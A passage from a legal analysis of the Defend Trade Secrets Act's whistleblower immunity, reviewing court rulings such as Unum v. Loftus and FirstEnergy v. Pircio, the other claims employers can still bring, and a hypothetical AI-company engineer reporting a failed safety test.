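The retaliation provision protects an individual "who files a lawsuit", but she has to show her lawyer the documents before the lawyer can decide whether to file. The attorney clause should cover that conversation, because retaliation for a protected report is itself a violation of law that the lawyer is investigating. The ban on other disclosures probably does not stop her from sending the same file to a regulator once she has sued, since that report would have its own immunity under the main provision. If there is doubt, her lawyer can ask the judge.

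Some state laws protect workers who report dangers that break no law. If such a worker sues for retaliation, subsection (b)(2) may not cover her, because it applies to people who reported a suspected violation of law. She can still disclose the secret in a document filed under seal, since the immunity for sealed filings does not depend on the reason for the suit.

### People who are not on the list

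The most important omissions from the statute's list of permitted recipients are journalists and the public. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, argue that firms can use trade-secret claims to keep journalists, watchdogs and criminal defendants from learning about dangerous, wrongful or biased activity. Immunity for a report does not cover a leak, so if Ruth sends her file to the FTC on Monday and to a newspaper on Tuesday, she is immune at most for the disclosure to the FTC.

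Outside researchers are not on the list either, however well qualified they are to judge a safety test. The owner's consent can cover disclosure to a researcher the company has hired to evaluate its model, but only within the terms of that contract. Family members are not on the list. The manager in *Christian* had shown some of the documents to her spouse, but that happened before the Act became law.

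An engineer who reports a failed test to her team or a director usually doesn't need the immunity, because the company owns the secret and usually allows such reports, so she has not misappropriated it. Her risk increases if the company has restricted the document to a few people and she sends it to an entire internal mailing list. She can then no longer argue that the company impliedly consented, and none of the recipients are government officials and few, if any, are attorneys. An internal report can also alert the company that she may report outside it, so she may want a lawyer's advice first.

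### Six invented disclosures

In each of these examples the file contains a trade secret. Everyone except the engineer in the last row suspects a violation of law.

| Disclosure | Permitted recipient? | In confidence? | Solely to report or investigate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth sends a marked test report to a named lawyer in the state attorney general's office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Immune |
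| A fired contractor gives files to his own lawyer, who sends them to the SEC in the hope of a reward | Yes, both | Yes, if the lawyer asks for confidential treatment | Probably; the reward depends on the report | Probably immune |
| An engineer sends a Senate aide evidence of fraud, with a plea for a new AI law | Probably, as an indirect report to the senator | Only if the office agrees to secrecy | Doubtful | At risk because of the second purpose |
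| A tester gives a file to a university researcher, who promises to pass it to the FTC | Doubtful; depends on "indirectly" | Weak; the researcher had no prior duty of secrecy | Yes, if the researcher does nothing else with it | Probably not immune |
| An analyst sends the same report to the FTC and to a journalist | FTC yes, journalist no | FTC yes, journalist no | Yes for the FTC, though the employer will cite the leak as evidence of another purpose | Possibly immune for the FTC report, not for the leak |
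| An engineer sues for an unpaid bonus and attaches secret code to her complaint under seal | Not required | The seal takes its place | Not required | Immune for the filing |

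## Does the immunity end a lawsuit early?

If Ruth's employer sues her over her report to the attorney general, she will want to raise the immunity in a motion to dismiss, because it will help her much less if she needs two years of litigation to establish it. The motion asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone, before discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. At that stage the judge must assume that the company's allegations are true. Courts have also generally treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, so Ruth has to raise and prove it, and the company's complaint is unlikely to contain the facts she needs.

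In seven federal rulings between 2016 and 2021, judges let the trade-secret claim continue five times and dismissed it twice. All seven came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

### *Unum Group v. Loftus*

Timothy Loftus joined the insurer Unum in 1985 and later directed its disability insurance benefits. In September 2016 a company lawyer interviewed him for an internal investigation into how Unum handled claims. Security cameras then recorded him leaving the building three times, first with two boxes and a briefcase, two days later with a shopping bag full of documents, and after that with his work laptop and another full bag. He returned the laptop but gave the papers to his lawyer.

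Unum sued in Massachusetts on 25 October for misappropriation under federal and state law, and for conversion (wrongfully keeping somebody else's property). Loftus asked the judge, Timothy Hillman, to dismiss the trade-secret claims. Hillman refused on 6 December. He could accept an affirmative defence such as immunity at that stage only if the complaint, together with sources such as public records, established it "with certitude", and this complaint did not. Nobody had examined the papers, and Loftus had filed no whistleblower suit for them to support. Hillman also could not tell whether the lawyer had received all of them, or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else.

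In the same order Hillman granted Unum a preliminary injunction, which binds the defendant while the case continues. He relied on the conversion claim alone, because Loftus's side had conceded that it was at least colourable, and he did not rule on the strength of the trade-secret claims. According to Menell's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Loftus and his lawyer had to hand every document to the court, destroy all copies and give nothing to any third party without the judge's permission. They also had to state in an affidavit whether anybody else had received documents, and how. Menell noted that "third party" presumably included the government. Loftus therefore could not take the papers to a regulator without asking first, and Unum could learn from the affidavits whether he had already done so.

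The injunction probably hurt Loftus more than the refusal to dismiss did. The immunity would not have blocked it directly, because it rested on the conversion claim, which is not a trade-secret claim. Menell argued that without the trade-secret claims, Unum would have had no basis for bringing the conversion claim in federal court. Unum could still have tried a state court.

According to the docket on PacerMonitor, a service that republishes court records, Loftus and his lawyer filed their affidavits on 27 December. Unum filed an agreement to end the case on 23 February 2017, four months after it began. The docket lists no later ruling on the immunity. Judges and lawyers still cite *Loftus* more than any other decision on the subject, although Hillman never decided whether Loftus was immune.

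Nine years later, Chief Judge Lance Walker issued a similar order in *Covetrus Inc. v. Taffere*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Aman Taffere had kept hundreds of screenshots of his former employer's confidential information and had threatened to disclose them. He said he took some of them to get legal advice and document his concerns. In December 2025, Walker told a forensic examiner to copy the screenshots for the company and then delete them from Taffere's phone and email account, but refused to let the examiner copy the whole phone. Walker relied on the company's contract claim and did not discuss the immunity. An employee in this position can lose her evidence in the first few months of a lawsuit, before a judge considers why she collected it.

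### Immunity from suit, or only a defence?

Menell argued that Hillman had treated the immunity Congress granted as a mere defence. The provision's heading is "Immunity", and Congress used the word again in the notice requirement. Menell compared the provision's protection with qualified immunity, which protects police officers and other officials from many lawsuits over their work. In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court described qualified immunity as an "immunity from suit" and told judges to rule on it as early as possible. Under Hillman's approach, Menell wrote, a company can put a whistleblower through a lawsuit merely by alleging a dispute about her motives.

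Under Menell's proposal, the employee would state under oath that she disclosed the documents only to officials or an attorney, in confidence, and solely to report or investigate a violation. The trade-secret claims would then end unless the company produced concrete evidence of a wider disclosure or an improper purpose. He also thought Unum should have paid Loftus's legal fees for bringing its claim in bad faith.

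The reply to Menell is that a complaint alone cannot show why somebody disclosed a document. The company usually cannot know, because the employee holds the evidence. Unum did not even know which papers Loftus had. An engineer who copies source code for a competitor can also give a copy to a lawyer and sign an affidavit as easily as Ruth can. If companies needed proof of purpose before discovery, Menell's rule would protect the engineer too, at least until the code turned up at the competitor.

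The comparison with qualified immunity also helps Menell less than it seems to. Qualified immunity is an affirmative defence too, but it often ends cases early because judges mainly ask whether the official broke clearly established law, which they can often answer from the complaint. The Supreme Court removed the official's good faith from the test in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), partly because disputes about state of mind kept weak cases going until trial. In the DTSA, by contrast, Congress made the immunity depend on the discloser's purpose, and even a judge who shares Menell's view of what Congress wanted has to deal with the word "solely" in the statute.

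Menell makes a stronger objection to the facts that Hillman wanted to see. Hillman gave weight to the absence of a whistleblower suit, although the attorney clause protects people who have not yet filed anything. False Claims Act suits also start under seal, so a judge may find no public record of a suit that exists. Hillman also asked whether Loftus "plans to use" the papers for another purpose. No complaint could rule that out, because a company suing an employee will not allege that her plans are innocent.

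### Allegations that kept claims alive

Christopher Young worked for Argos, a ready-mix concrete company. In 2013 he filed a False Claims Act suit accusing Argos of price fixing, and he gave his lawyer company documents to prepare it. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to pursue the case, and in 2016 his lawyer moved to drop it. Around that time Argos fired Young, saying it had lost confidence in his management, and he went to work for a competitor. Two years later Argos sued him and his new employer, alleging that he had secretly printed and photographed documents, recorded private conversations and taken papers from his personnel file.

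Young claimed immunity, and his own lawsuit was good evidence that he had been investigating a suspected violation. But in June 2019 the federal court in northern Georgia refused to dismiss Argos's claim against him. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) explains that the court focused on Argos's allegation that much of the information had nothing to do with price fixing. The law firm thought the ruling was sound on that record, but warned that the immunity would mean little if a company could defeat it just by alleging that some of the documents were irrelevant. It also suspected from the delay that Argos was retaliating.

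That warning deserves weight because *Argos* brings back, as evidence of purpose, the relevance test that some judges applied before 2016, and does so before the employee can offer evidence of her own. Still, taking irrelevant documents can be a fair clue to purpose. If someone takes pricing files unrelated to her complaint and then joins a competitor, a judge has reason to want to know more.

A company can also point to what happened after the disclosure. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, the cardiologist Sherman Sorensen alleged that a colleague, Gerald Polukoff, had obtained a hard drive with information on about 10,000 patients by falsely telling a technician that he was taking over the practice. Polukoff used the drive in a False Claims Act suit that accused Sorensen of billing for unnecessary procedures, and the Department of Justice also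 received it. Sorensen alleged that Polukoff and his lawyers also used the drive to recruit former patients for malpractice suits.

In April 2020 Judge Ted Stewart wrote that the provision "may immunize" the disclosures to the department and to attorneys. The Ohio court later described those disclosures as protected, which implied a firmer ruling than he made. Stewart held that nobody could seriously argue that all the alleged conduct was "solely" for reporting or investigating, and he let the claim continue. Sorensen had sued law firms as well as individuals, and Stewart did not discuss whether a firm can be "an individual".

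Elsewhere in the opinion, on a different defence, Stewart explained that a motion to dismiss disposes of whole claims, not parts of them. This is a serious problem for whistleblowers. If an employee made nine protected disclosures and the company plausibly alleges one unprotected use, the immunity may not end the case, and she would have to wait for a later stage to remove the protected disclosures.

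William Garcia had worked for Vertical Screen, a firm that checks job applicants, and was already suing it in two cases, one over overtime pay and one over disability discrimination and retaliation. The firm counterclaimed in the discrimination case because he had emailed company documents to himself a week before it fired him. Garcia said he had given them to his lawyers for the overtime case. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc* (2020), Judge Eduardo Robreno of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania called the immunity argument "premature" because he had too little information, and he repeated Hillman's list of unanswered questions, this time about Garcia. The appeals court decision he cited on immunity as an affirmative defence concerned qualified immunity, the doctrine on which Menell had relied. The parties were still litigating in March 2022, when the court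 issued another opinion in *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2022).

### The two early dismissals

Two years before *Garcia*, a court in the same federal district in Pennsylvania granted the first early dismissal, in *Christian v. Lannett*. Wendy Christian had sued the drug company Lannett for discrimination, and Lannett counterclaimed over documents her lawyers produced in the suit. Her only relevant disclosure after the DTSA took effect was to her own lawyers, under the judge's discovery order. In March 2018 the court held that this disclosure "falls within the immunized disclosure parameters", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *2018 Trade Secrets Litigation Roundup*. The court also noted that Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that Christian or her lawyers meant to give the documents to anyone but Lannett.

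That last point is close to what Menell had asked for, because the court expected the company to offer facts about an improper purpose. But Christian's circumstances were unusually favorable, and few whistleblowers will have a discovery order to rely on. Lannett was suing her over papers that a judge had required her side to produce, and the company was the only party outside her legal team that had received them under that order.

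Michael Pircio, the consultant who took the FirstEnergy files, had no lawsuit of his own when the two companies sued him. They anticipated his defence and asked the court to declare that he could not use the immunity, a request they later abandoned. They also attached to their complaint the letter in which his lawyer said who had received the documents.

In March 2021 Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade-secret claims because the companies' own papers established the immunity defence and nothing in their complaint contradicted it. He agreed with the companies that the immunity is an affirmative defence and that courts rarely dismiss a case on one. When they argued that discovery might reveal another purpose, he answered that discovery "is not a fishing expedition" and that speculation about what it might uncover could not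 save a claim from dismissal.

Calabrese distinguished *Loftus* on the ground that Hillman had no comparable record. The difference between the two cases may have been small, because Loftus's lawyer had also written to the company, four days before Unum sued, to say that Loftus had given him the documents for legal analysis. But in the part Menell quotes, the lawyer did not say that nobody else had them. Calabrese noted that Pircio's lawyer had followed the wording of the statute, so a precise letter may be the easiest way for a whistleblower's lawyer to protect a client.

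The companies also argued that Pircio was still liable for opening files unrelated to his work, because misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, while the immunity covers "disclosure". Calabrese rejected this because the statutory definition of "improper means" lists theft, bribery and similar wrongs but does not mention going beyond one's permitted access. He thought it close to nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for disclosing a document but not for obtaining it.

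Calabrese's practical point is good, since nobody can disclose a document without first acquiring it. His textual argument is weaker. The definition of "improper means" introduces its list of wrongs with the word "includes", so the list may not be complete, and it covers breach of a duty of secrecy. In *Garcia*, Robreno inferred from an employee's email to himself that the employee might have acquired the documents by theft or by breaching his confidentiality agreement. A company that follows Robreno could plead its case as one about acquisition, and it is uncertain how many judges would then agree with Calabrese.

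Companies can also avoid FirstEnergy's mistake by leaving the letter out of the complaint. A judge may consider a document that the defendant attaches to her motion to dismiss if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claims. A company that never mentions the letter may keep it out of the judge's view for months. But the company cannot invent a leak, because federal rules require factual allegations to have evidence behind them or be likely to have it later.

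Even Pircio's case did not end quickly. The ruling came more than six months after his lawyer's letter, and he had already accepted an agreed injunction. The companies could still take their remaining state-law claims to an Ohio court. In October 2020 Pircio said that FirstEnergy had sued to make an example of him, according to ExchangeMonitor's *FirstEnergy On Alleged Mission to 'Out' Whistleblower to Send Message* (2020). If so, the suit may have partly served that purpose even though FirstEnergy lost on the immunity.

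### Who sues first

Troutman's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* advises companies to sue first. The firm reasons that the company's complaint then sets the narrative and limits what the judge can consider on a motion to dismiss. *Loftus* and *Christian* seem to support this. In *Loftus*, Unum sued first, so Hillman worked from Unum's account. The court in *Christian* already had the employee's discrimination case in front of it, because she had sued first, and could see what the documents were for.

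The other rulings complicate the advice.

| Case | Who went to court first | Trade-secret claim | What decided the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus*, December 2016 | Company | Continued | Complaint did not show what he took, who had it or what he planned |
| *Christian v. Lannett*, March 2018 | Employee | Dismissed | Her lawyers received the papers under a discovery order |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, October 2018 | Company | Continued | Judge could not tell what she told a state agency, or whether in confidence |
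| *Argos v. Young*, June 2019 | Employee | Continued | Company alleged that he took much that was irrelevant to his suit |
| *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, April 2020 | Whistleblower | Continued | Alleged use of the data to recruit malpractice clients |
| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen*, May 2020 | Employee | Continued | Counterclaims did not show what he gave his lawyers |
| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*, March 2021 | Company | Dismissed | Companies attached his lawyer's letter to their complaint |

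Whistleblowers who sued first won one motion out of four, and those whom the company sued first won one out of three. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that suing first is not enough to win. When Ruth asks a judge to dismiss a company's counterclaim, the judge assumes that the counterclaim is true, not that her own complaint is. Her earlier lawsuit proves that she had a legal grievance, but not which files she gave her lawyer. In *Argos* the earlier suit may have hurt the employee, since the company could use its subject to argue that his other documents were irrelevant.

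Filing first has a more modest benefit. It shows the judge a suspected violation, which Loftus lacked, and makes it harder for the company to present itself as the victim of an ordinary theft. But an employee who rushes to court may file before her lawyer has worked out whether she has a case.

### Deciding the immunity on evidence

All seven rulings came on motions to dismiss. None of the judges weighed evidence to decide what an employee's purpose had been, so there is little guidance on how much proof "solely" requires.

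Foley & Lardner suggested that Loftus might have done better to file an answer and then move for judgment on the pleadings, which would have put his account in front of the judge. That would probably have helped only with facts that Unum did not dispute, because a judge deciding such a motion still resolves factual disputes in favour of the party opposing it.

Summary judgment is more promising. It lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Ruth could ask for it soon after the company sues, with affidavits from herself and her lawyer and a list of the files. The company would have to answer with evidence. This is nearly the procedure Menell wanted, except that the company can first ask the judge for time to gather facts. The judge could limit that fact-gathering to who received the files and why, and put off expensive questions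 such as whether the files contain trade secrets. For most whistleblowers, early summary judgment is probably the best realistic outcome, although it would still cost far more than a motion to dismiss.

Reaching summary judgment would also take a long time in an ordinary case. Mondaq (2026), citing the data firm Lex Machina, reports that the 499 federal trade-secret cases that reached summary judgment between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 796 days to get there. The 157 that reached trial took a median of 1,124 days. These figures cover all kinds of trade-secret cases, and a motion limited to the immunity could come sooner. An employee who loses her motion to dismiss can still expect a company with a large legal budget to keep litigating in the meantime.

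### No settled answer on appeal

No federal appeals court appears to have settled whether the immunity should end a case at the outset, or who has to prove the employee's purpose. Mondaq's May 2026 review of the Act's first ten years covers appeals court rulings on several other questions and none on the immunity, but it lists only highlights, so this evidence is limited.

The Ohio court in *Pircio* wrote that an appeals court had reversed the *Sorensen* decision on other grounds without addressing the immunity. But the appeals court ruled in August 2019, on Sorensen's racketeering claim, and Stewart didn't write his passage on the immunity until the following April, after the case had returned to him, so that appeal did not test his reasoning.

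An appeals court is unlikely to rule on this question soon, because a defendant normally cannot appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a claim until the case is over, and most cases settle first. In *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985), the Supreme Court let officials who claim qualified immunity appeal at once, because an immunity from suit is lost if the case goes to trial. A whistleblower could ask for the same treatment, and Menell's reading of the DTSA would support her. But in *Johnson v. Jones* (1995), the Court refused immediate appeals where the dispute was about what the evidence could prove, and a dispute about an employee's purpose looks much like that.

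### Seven rulings in more than 9,500 cases

Trade secret owners have filed more than 9,500 DTSA cases in federal district courts since 2016, according to a count reported by Mondaq. Seven immunity rulings are fewer than one for every thousand cases. Even if the true number of rulings were ten times higher, it would be less than one per cent of the number of cases.

The comparison cannot show how well the immunity works, because most of those 9,500 cases have nothing to do with whistleblowing. Levine and Seaman's *The DTSA at One* (2018) examined nearly 500 cases from the Act's first year and found that the typical defendant was a former employee accused of taking secrets to a competitor. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of people who were sued after showing a secret to an official or an attorney, which neither that study nor the Mondaq figures provide.

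Seven is also an undercount of the disputes in which the immunity mattered, because it leaves out judges' unexplained orders, cases in state courts, where the immunity also applies, and cases in which an employee raised the defence and then settled. Mondaq reports that 65 per cent of federal trade-secret cases between 2023 and 2025 probably ended in settlement. In *Softketeers v. Regal West*, a 2020 California case that FirstEnergy and Clearsulting cited against Pircio, one side conceded that the other had stated a valid trade-secret claim, so the judge let the claim proceed without explaining how far the immunity reached.

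A low number of rulings could have two opposite explanations. Companies may have learned not to sue people who go to a lawyer or a regulator, or employees may have read decisions like *Loftus*, or heard about them from a lawyer, and decided not to disclose documents.

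## Which claims can an employer still bring?

Section 1833(b) removes liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for the "disclosure" of a secret. An employer that expects this immunity to succeed can therefore still sue over how the employee obtained the secret, or under another kind of law, such as contract.

Companies often bring several claims together. In a 2025 case in the federal district court in Delaware, a company sued an individual under the federal and Iowa trade-secret statutes and for breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty, conversion and computer fraud. If that defendant had been a whistleblower, the immunity would have directly covered only the trade-secret claims.

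### Downloading and keeping the file

Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, so Ruth's employer could concede that she was free to send the test report to the attorney general and still claim that she misappropriated it when she downloaded it.

Most employees don't need the immunity to defend against a claim that they misappropriated trade secrets by acquiring or keeping them. An engineer who opens a report that her job allows her to open has not used improper means. *Illinois Court Dismisses Trade Secret Claims* (Grimes and Khorram, 2020) describes *Packaging Corp. v. Croner*, in which a federal court in Illinois held that merely possessing trade secrets does not violate the DTSA. Under that ruling, keeping the file afterwards is not misappropriation either.

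An employee who borrowed a colleague's password or got into a folder closed to her needs the immunity to cover acquisition, but the wording gives her little help. Congress let people who sue for retaliation "use" a secret in court, so it evidently chose its verbs deliberately. Taylor and Stein conclude that a whistleblower can still be liable for how she acquired the secrets.

The employee's best argument is Judge Calabrese's practical point in *Pircio* that immunity for disclosing a document should also cover obtaining it. A court could take a middle course and hold that the immunity covers the ordinary steps in a protected disclosure, such as copying a file and taking it to a lawyer, but not a break-in. That would respect the provision's purpose, although a strict reader would object that the statute's text does not make this distinction.

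### The rule on unlawful access

Subsection (b)(5) is a rule of construction, an instruction to judges on how to read the rest of subsection (b). Nothing in the immunity authorises an act "otherwise prohibited by law" or limits liability for it, except as "expressly provided". The provision's only example of such an act is "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

FirstEnergy and Clearsulting relied on this rule to argue that Pircio was still liable for opening files unrelated to his work. An employer can also argue that the immunity does not "expressly" provide for acquiring trade secrets.

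Calabrese read the rule differently. He noticed that Congress wrote "unauthorized means" instead of "improper means", the phrase that trade-secret law defines. On his reading, a company may still sue under other statutes, such as the federal law against hacking, if the facts support it, but it cannot use the unlawful access to take away the immunity for disclosure.

He was probably right about that. If obtaining a document improperly cancelled the immunity, employers could defeat it by restricting access, as Levine feared. But his reading does not rule out a separate claim for acquisition. An employer bringing that claim hardly needs subsection (b)(5), because the immunity covers only "disclosure". An employee who breaks into a locked folder and sends the contents to a regulator may therefore be liable for breaking in, even if immune for sending them.

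### Computer-access claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The government can prosecute violators, and victims can sue them.

In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, the company's CFAA and trade-secret claims both survived the motion to dismiss. Bodor had allegedly emailed documents to herself and taken a laptop without authorisation. According to the summary in *Pircio*, she also photographed documents with her phone and deleted information from her work account. The judge doubted that the immunity applied because, as quoted by Taylor and Stein, Bodor did "not establish that the CFAA is a 'trade secret law'".

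That wording leaves room for a better argument in another case, but it is hard to think of one. The CFAA protects computers whether or not the information on them is secret. Pircio did not argue that the immunity covered the CFAA claim against him, and Calabrese wrote that it does not.

An employee's real defence to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is that she did not hack anything. In a 2015 California case, SunPower accused employees of plugging USB devices into its system and copying data. Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim because they were authorised to see the data while they worked there. According to Proskauer's *Federal Court Dismisses Computer Fraud and Abuse Act Claim* (2015), he called the CFAA "an anti-hacking statute, not a misappropriation statute". Pircio won on similar grounds after Clearsulting conceded that he was not a hacker.

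The Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the CFAA in June 2021, three months after *Pircio*. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the CFAA covers people who enter files or folders that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The Court left open whether a written policy is enough to put a folder off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

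After *Van Buren*, Bodor's emails to herself would probably not support a CFAA claim if she was free to open the documents, but the allegation that she took a laptop without permission might support one. Another part of the CFAA covers damage to data, so an employee who wipes her laptop to hide what she copied may give her employer a stronger claim than the copying did.

To bring the usual civil claim, a company must also show a loss of at least $5,000. In an Illinois case against a former employee of Taylor Made Express, the company did not show a loss that large, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2024).

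State computer laws can be broader than the federal one. Ohio makes it a crime to exceed one's authority on a computer network, and lets crime victims sue. Calabrese left the Ohio claim against Pircio for a state court to decide. California's Penal Code section 502 forbids taking or copying data without permission, and in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) the federal appeals court for the western states held that the section does not require unauthorised access. An engineer who was free to open a file could therefore defeat the federal claim and still have to defend the state one.

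### The missing word "contract"

Menell wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Congress was targeting the misuse of NDAs, but the immunity provision does not mention liability for breaching one. A company can drop its trade-secret claim and sue for breach of contract over the same disclosure.

One textual argument that the immunity covers contracts anyway is that employers must give notice of it in any agreement on the use of confidential information. It would be strange if Congress made a company describe the immunity in the same contract under which it could sue the employee for an immune disclosure.

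The other argument depends on section 1838, which preserves other legal remedies for misappropriation "except as provided in section 1833(b)". According to *Whistleblower Protections*, part of a treatise comparing the federal and Texas statutes, that exception displaces other remedies, including those under state law. If damages for breaking an NDA are a remedy for misappropriation, they might be displaced too.

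The stronger argument is that the immunity does not bar contract claims. The exception in section 1838 goes only as far as section 1833(b), which is limited to "trade secret law". The Uniform Trade Secrets Act treats contractual remedies as separate, even when they are based on misappropriation of a trade secret. And when Congress wanted to override contracts in the securities-fraud statute, it did so expressly.

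The gap also covers information that is not a trade secret. If the document Ruth disclosed contains no trade secrets, the company has no trade-secret claim for the immunity to defeat, but it can still sue under the NDA.

In *Pircio*, the employment agreement incorporated the immunity, and Calabrese held that Clearsulting could not sue Pircio for breach of contract over conduct that the immunity protected. The company argued that its complaint was about downloading, and he left open whether some of the contract claim might survive on that basis. The decision helps employees whose contracts contain similar language, but it does not establish that the immunity overrides contracts that do not mention it.

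### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

Judges can refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A California case shows how this rule applies to whistleblowers, because the employer brought no trade-secret claim.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported what he believed was wrongdoing to the bank's regulator and sued for retaliation in October 2015. *The New York Times* covered the lawsuit the next morning, the bank's share price fell sharply, and within about a week the bank had sued him. According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, the bank brought eight claims: breach of contract, conversion, breach of the duty of loyalty, negligence, fraud, unfair business practices, and violations of the state and federal computer laws.

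In a 2017 ruling on Erhart's whistleblower defences, Judge Cynthia Bashant found that the bank could not enforce its confidentiality agreement against his reports to the government, according to her later summary in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020). She left a jury to decide whether taking files, including the chief executive's personal tax returns, was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. According to Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog*, Erhart had also emailed information to his mother and downloaded documents on his girlfriend's computer, and Bashant left those acts to the jury as well.

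The test is fair, but it requires the kind of case-by-case judgment that Menell wanted to replace in trade-secret law. Taking one relevant report is much easier to defend than taking a whole folder.

Courts have been firmer about disclosures to the press. Bashant held that the whistleblower statutes did not protect disclosures to journalists, and an Illinois court held the same in *UL LLC v. Callington* in August 2025. Joshua Callington audited working conditions at suppliers and became a named source for a *New York Times* article about audits that had missed child labour. UL alleged that he had taken more than 76,000 documents and sued him for misappropriation, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest but found that laws protecting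 reports to the authorities did not excuse him for giving confidential information to a newspaper.

Neither ruling depended on an employee showing a document to her own lawyer. A court that protects the report should usually protect the consultation too, since many people need legal advice before they can report sensibly. That protection seems likely but is not settled.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule expressly bars enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to block such communication.

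The SEC can act before an agreement has silenced anyone. In 2015 it brought its first case under the rule against KBR, an engineering company that had required witnesses in internal investigations to get its lawyers' permission before discussing the investigations. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the wording had stopped from speaking. Arnold & Porter count 34 enforcement actions over restrictive agreements. Some were against private companies, which matters for AI because some leading developers have been private. In 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC arguing that the company's NDAs broke the agency's rules.

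The rule also covers only communication with SEC staff about securities law, so it would not protect Ruth's report to the attorney general about advertising. It would apply if her employer had repeated the false safety claim to investors and she reported that to the SEC. An employee cannot sue under the rule, but she can cite it when she asks a judge not to enforce her NDA. Bashant relied partly on the SEC's regulations when she declined to enforce Erhart's NDA.

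### Conversion and disloyalty

An employer can still sue for conversion, the claim that forced Loftus to give up his documents. The claim is strongest for boxes of paper and laptops, because the owner no longer has them. Courts are less consistent about electronic copies, since a company that still has the original has not lost the use of it.

A claim for breach of loyalty rests on employees' duty not to act against their employer's interests while they work for it. A company may argue that an engineer who secretly collects documents for a lawyer breaches this duty. Judge Bashant answered this argument well in *Erhart*. She reasoned that if a whistleblower statute allows an employee to give documents to the government, the employer cannot treat the same conduct as a tort.

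State trade-secret statutes can also bar these claims. Most versions of the uniform act displace other tort claims based on misappropriation, so that a company cannot avoid the statute's requirements by renaming the claim. In 2020 Judge Bashant held that California's act displaced the bank's claims for fraud, negligence, conversion and disloyalty to the extent that they concerned business information. She rejected the bank's objection that the information was not a trade secret, and refused its late request to add a trade-secret claim.

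The immunity is more useful where trade-secret law displaces other tort claims. A company in California that cannot sue for conversion over business information has to bring a trade-secret claim, which the immunity may defeat, or a contract claim, which the act does not affect. The result may differ elsewhere, because some courts displace only claims about information that qualifies as a trade secret, and New York still uses judge-made rules, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) notes.

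Bashant made an exception for customers' and employees' personal information. She compared the bank's claim over that information to one over a data breach and let it go to trial. An AI safety report might contain users' conversations or testers' names, and an employee would be wise to leave those out if she can.

Six of the bank's claims reached a jury in 2022: breach of contract, conversion, disloyalty, negligence and the two computer claims (*Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*, S.D. Cal. 2023). The jury rejected all six and awarded Erhart $1.5 million (Jury Verdict Alert, *Whistleblower sues bank employer*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal in October 2025 (Law360, *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart*, 2025), ten years after the case began. The chief executive also sued Erhart for invasion of privacy and won at trial, but an appeals court overturned that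 verdict (Konnath, *Axos Bank CEO's Privacy Trial Win Tossed On Appeal*, 2023).

Erhart's case shows that an employer can keep a whistleblower in court for a decade without alleging that he misappropriated a trade secret. However, the bank sued before the DTSA existed, and Erhart's victory does not show that such claims usually fail.

### A safety report on a work laptop

Suppose Ruth consults a lawyer before she reports anything. The failed test report is on her work laptop, in a folder she is allowed to open. She copies it to a memory stick, gives the stick to the lawyer in confidence and asks only whether the company's advertisement is illegal. Her NDA forbids her to disclose internal documents and requires her to return company material. The company finds out, fires her and sues.

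| Claim | Does the immunity answer it? | What else might help her |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret claim over the disclosure | Yes | The report may not be a trade secret |
| Trade-secret claim over the copying | Uncertain | She used no improper means |
| Breach of the NDA by showing the report to a lawyer | Probably not, unless the NDA incorporates the immunity | Public policy |
| Breach of the NDA by copying or keeping the report | Probably not, unless the NDA incorporates the immunity and a court extends it to copying | Public policy, if she reasonably needed the copy |
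| Conversion | No | The company still has the original; some state laws displace the claim |
| Breach of loyalty | No | Public policy; some state laws displace the claim |
| Federal computer-access claim | No | She was free to open the folder; the company may not have lost $5,000 |
| State computer-access claim | No | Depends on the state's wording |

Rule 21F-17 does not appear in the table because Ruth has gone to a lawyer about advertising, not to the SEC about securities.

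If she gives the lawyer the laptop itself, the conversion claim becomes much stronger, and the lawyer receives every other file on it, possibly including the company's own privileged legal advice. If she logs back in after the company fires her, she can no longer say she had permission.

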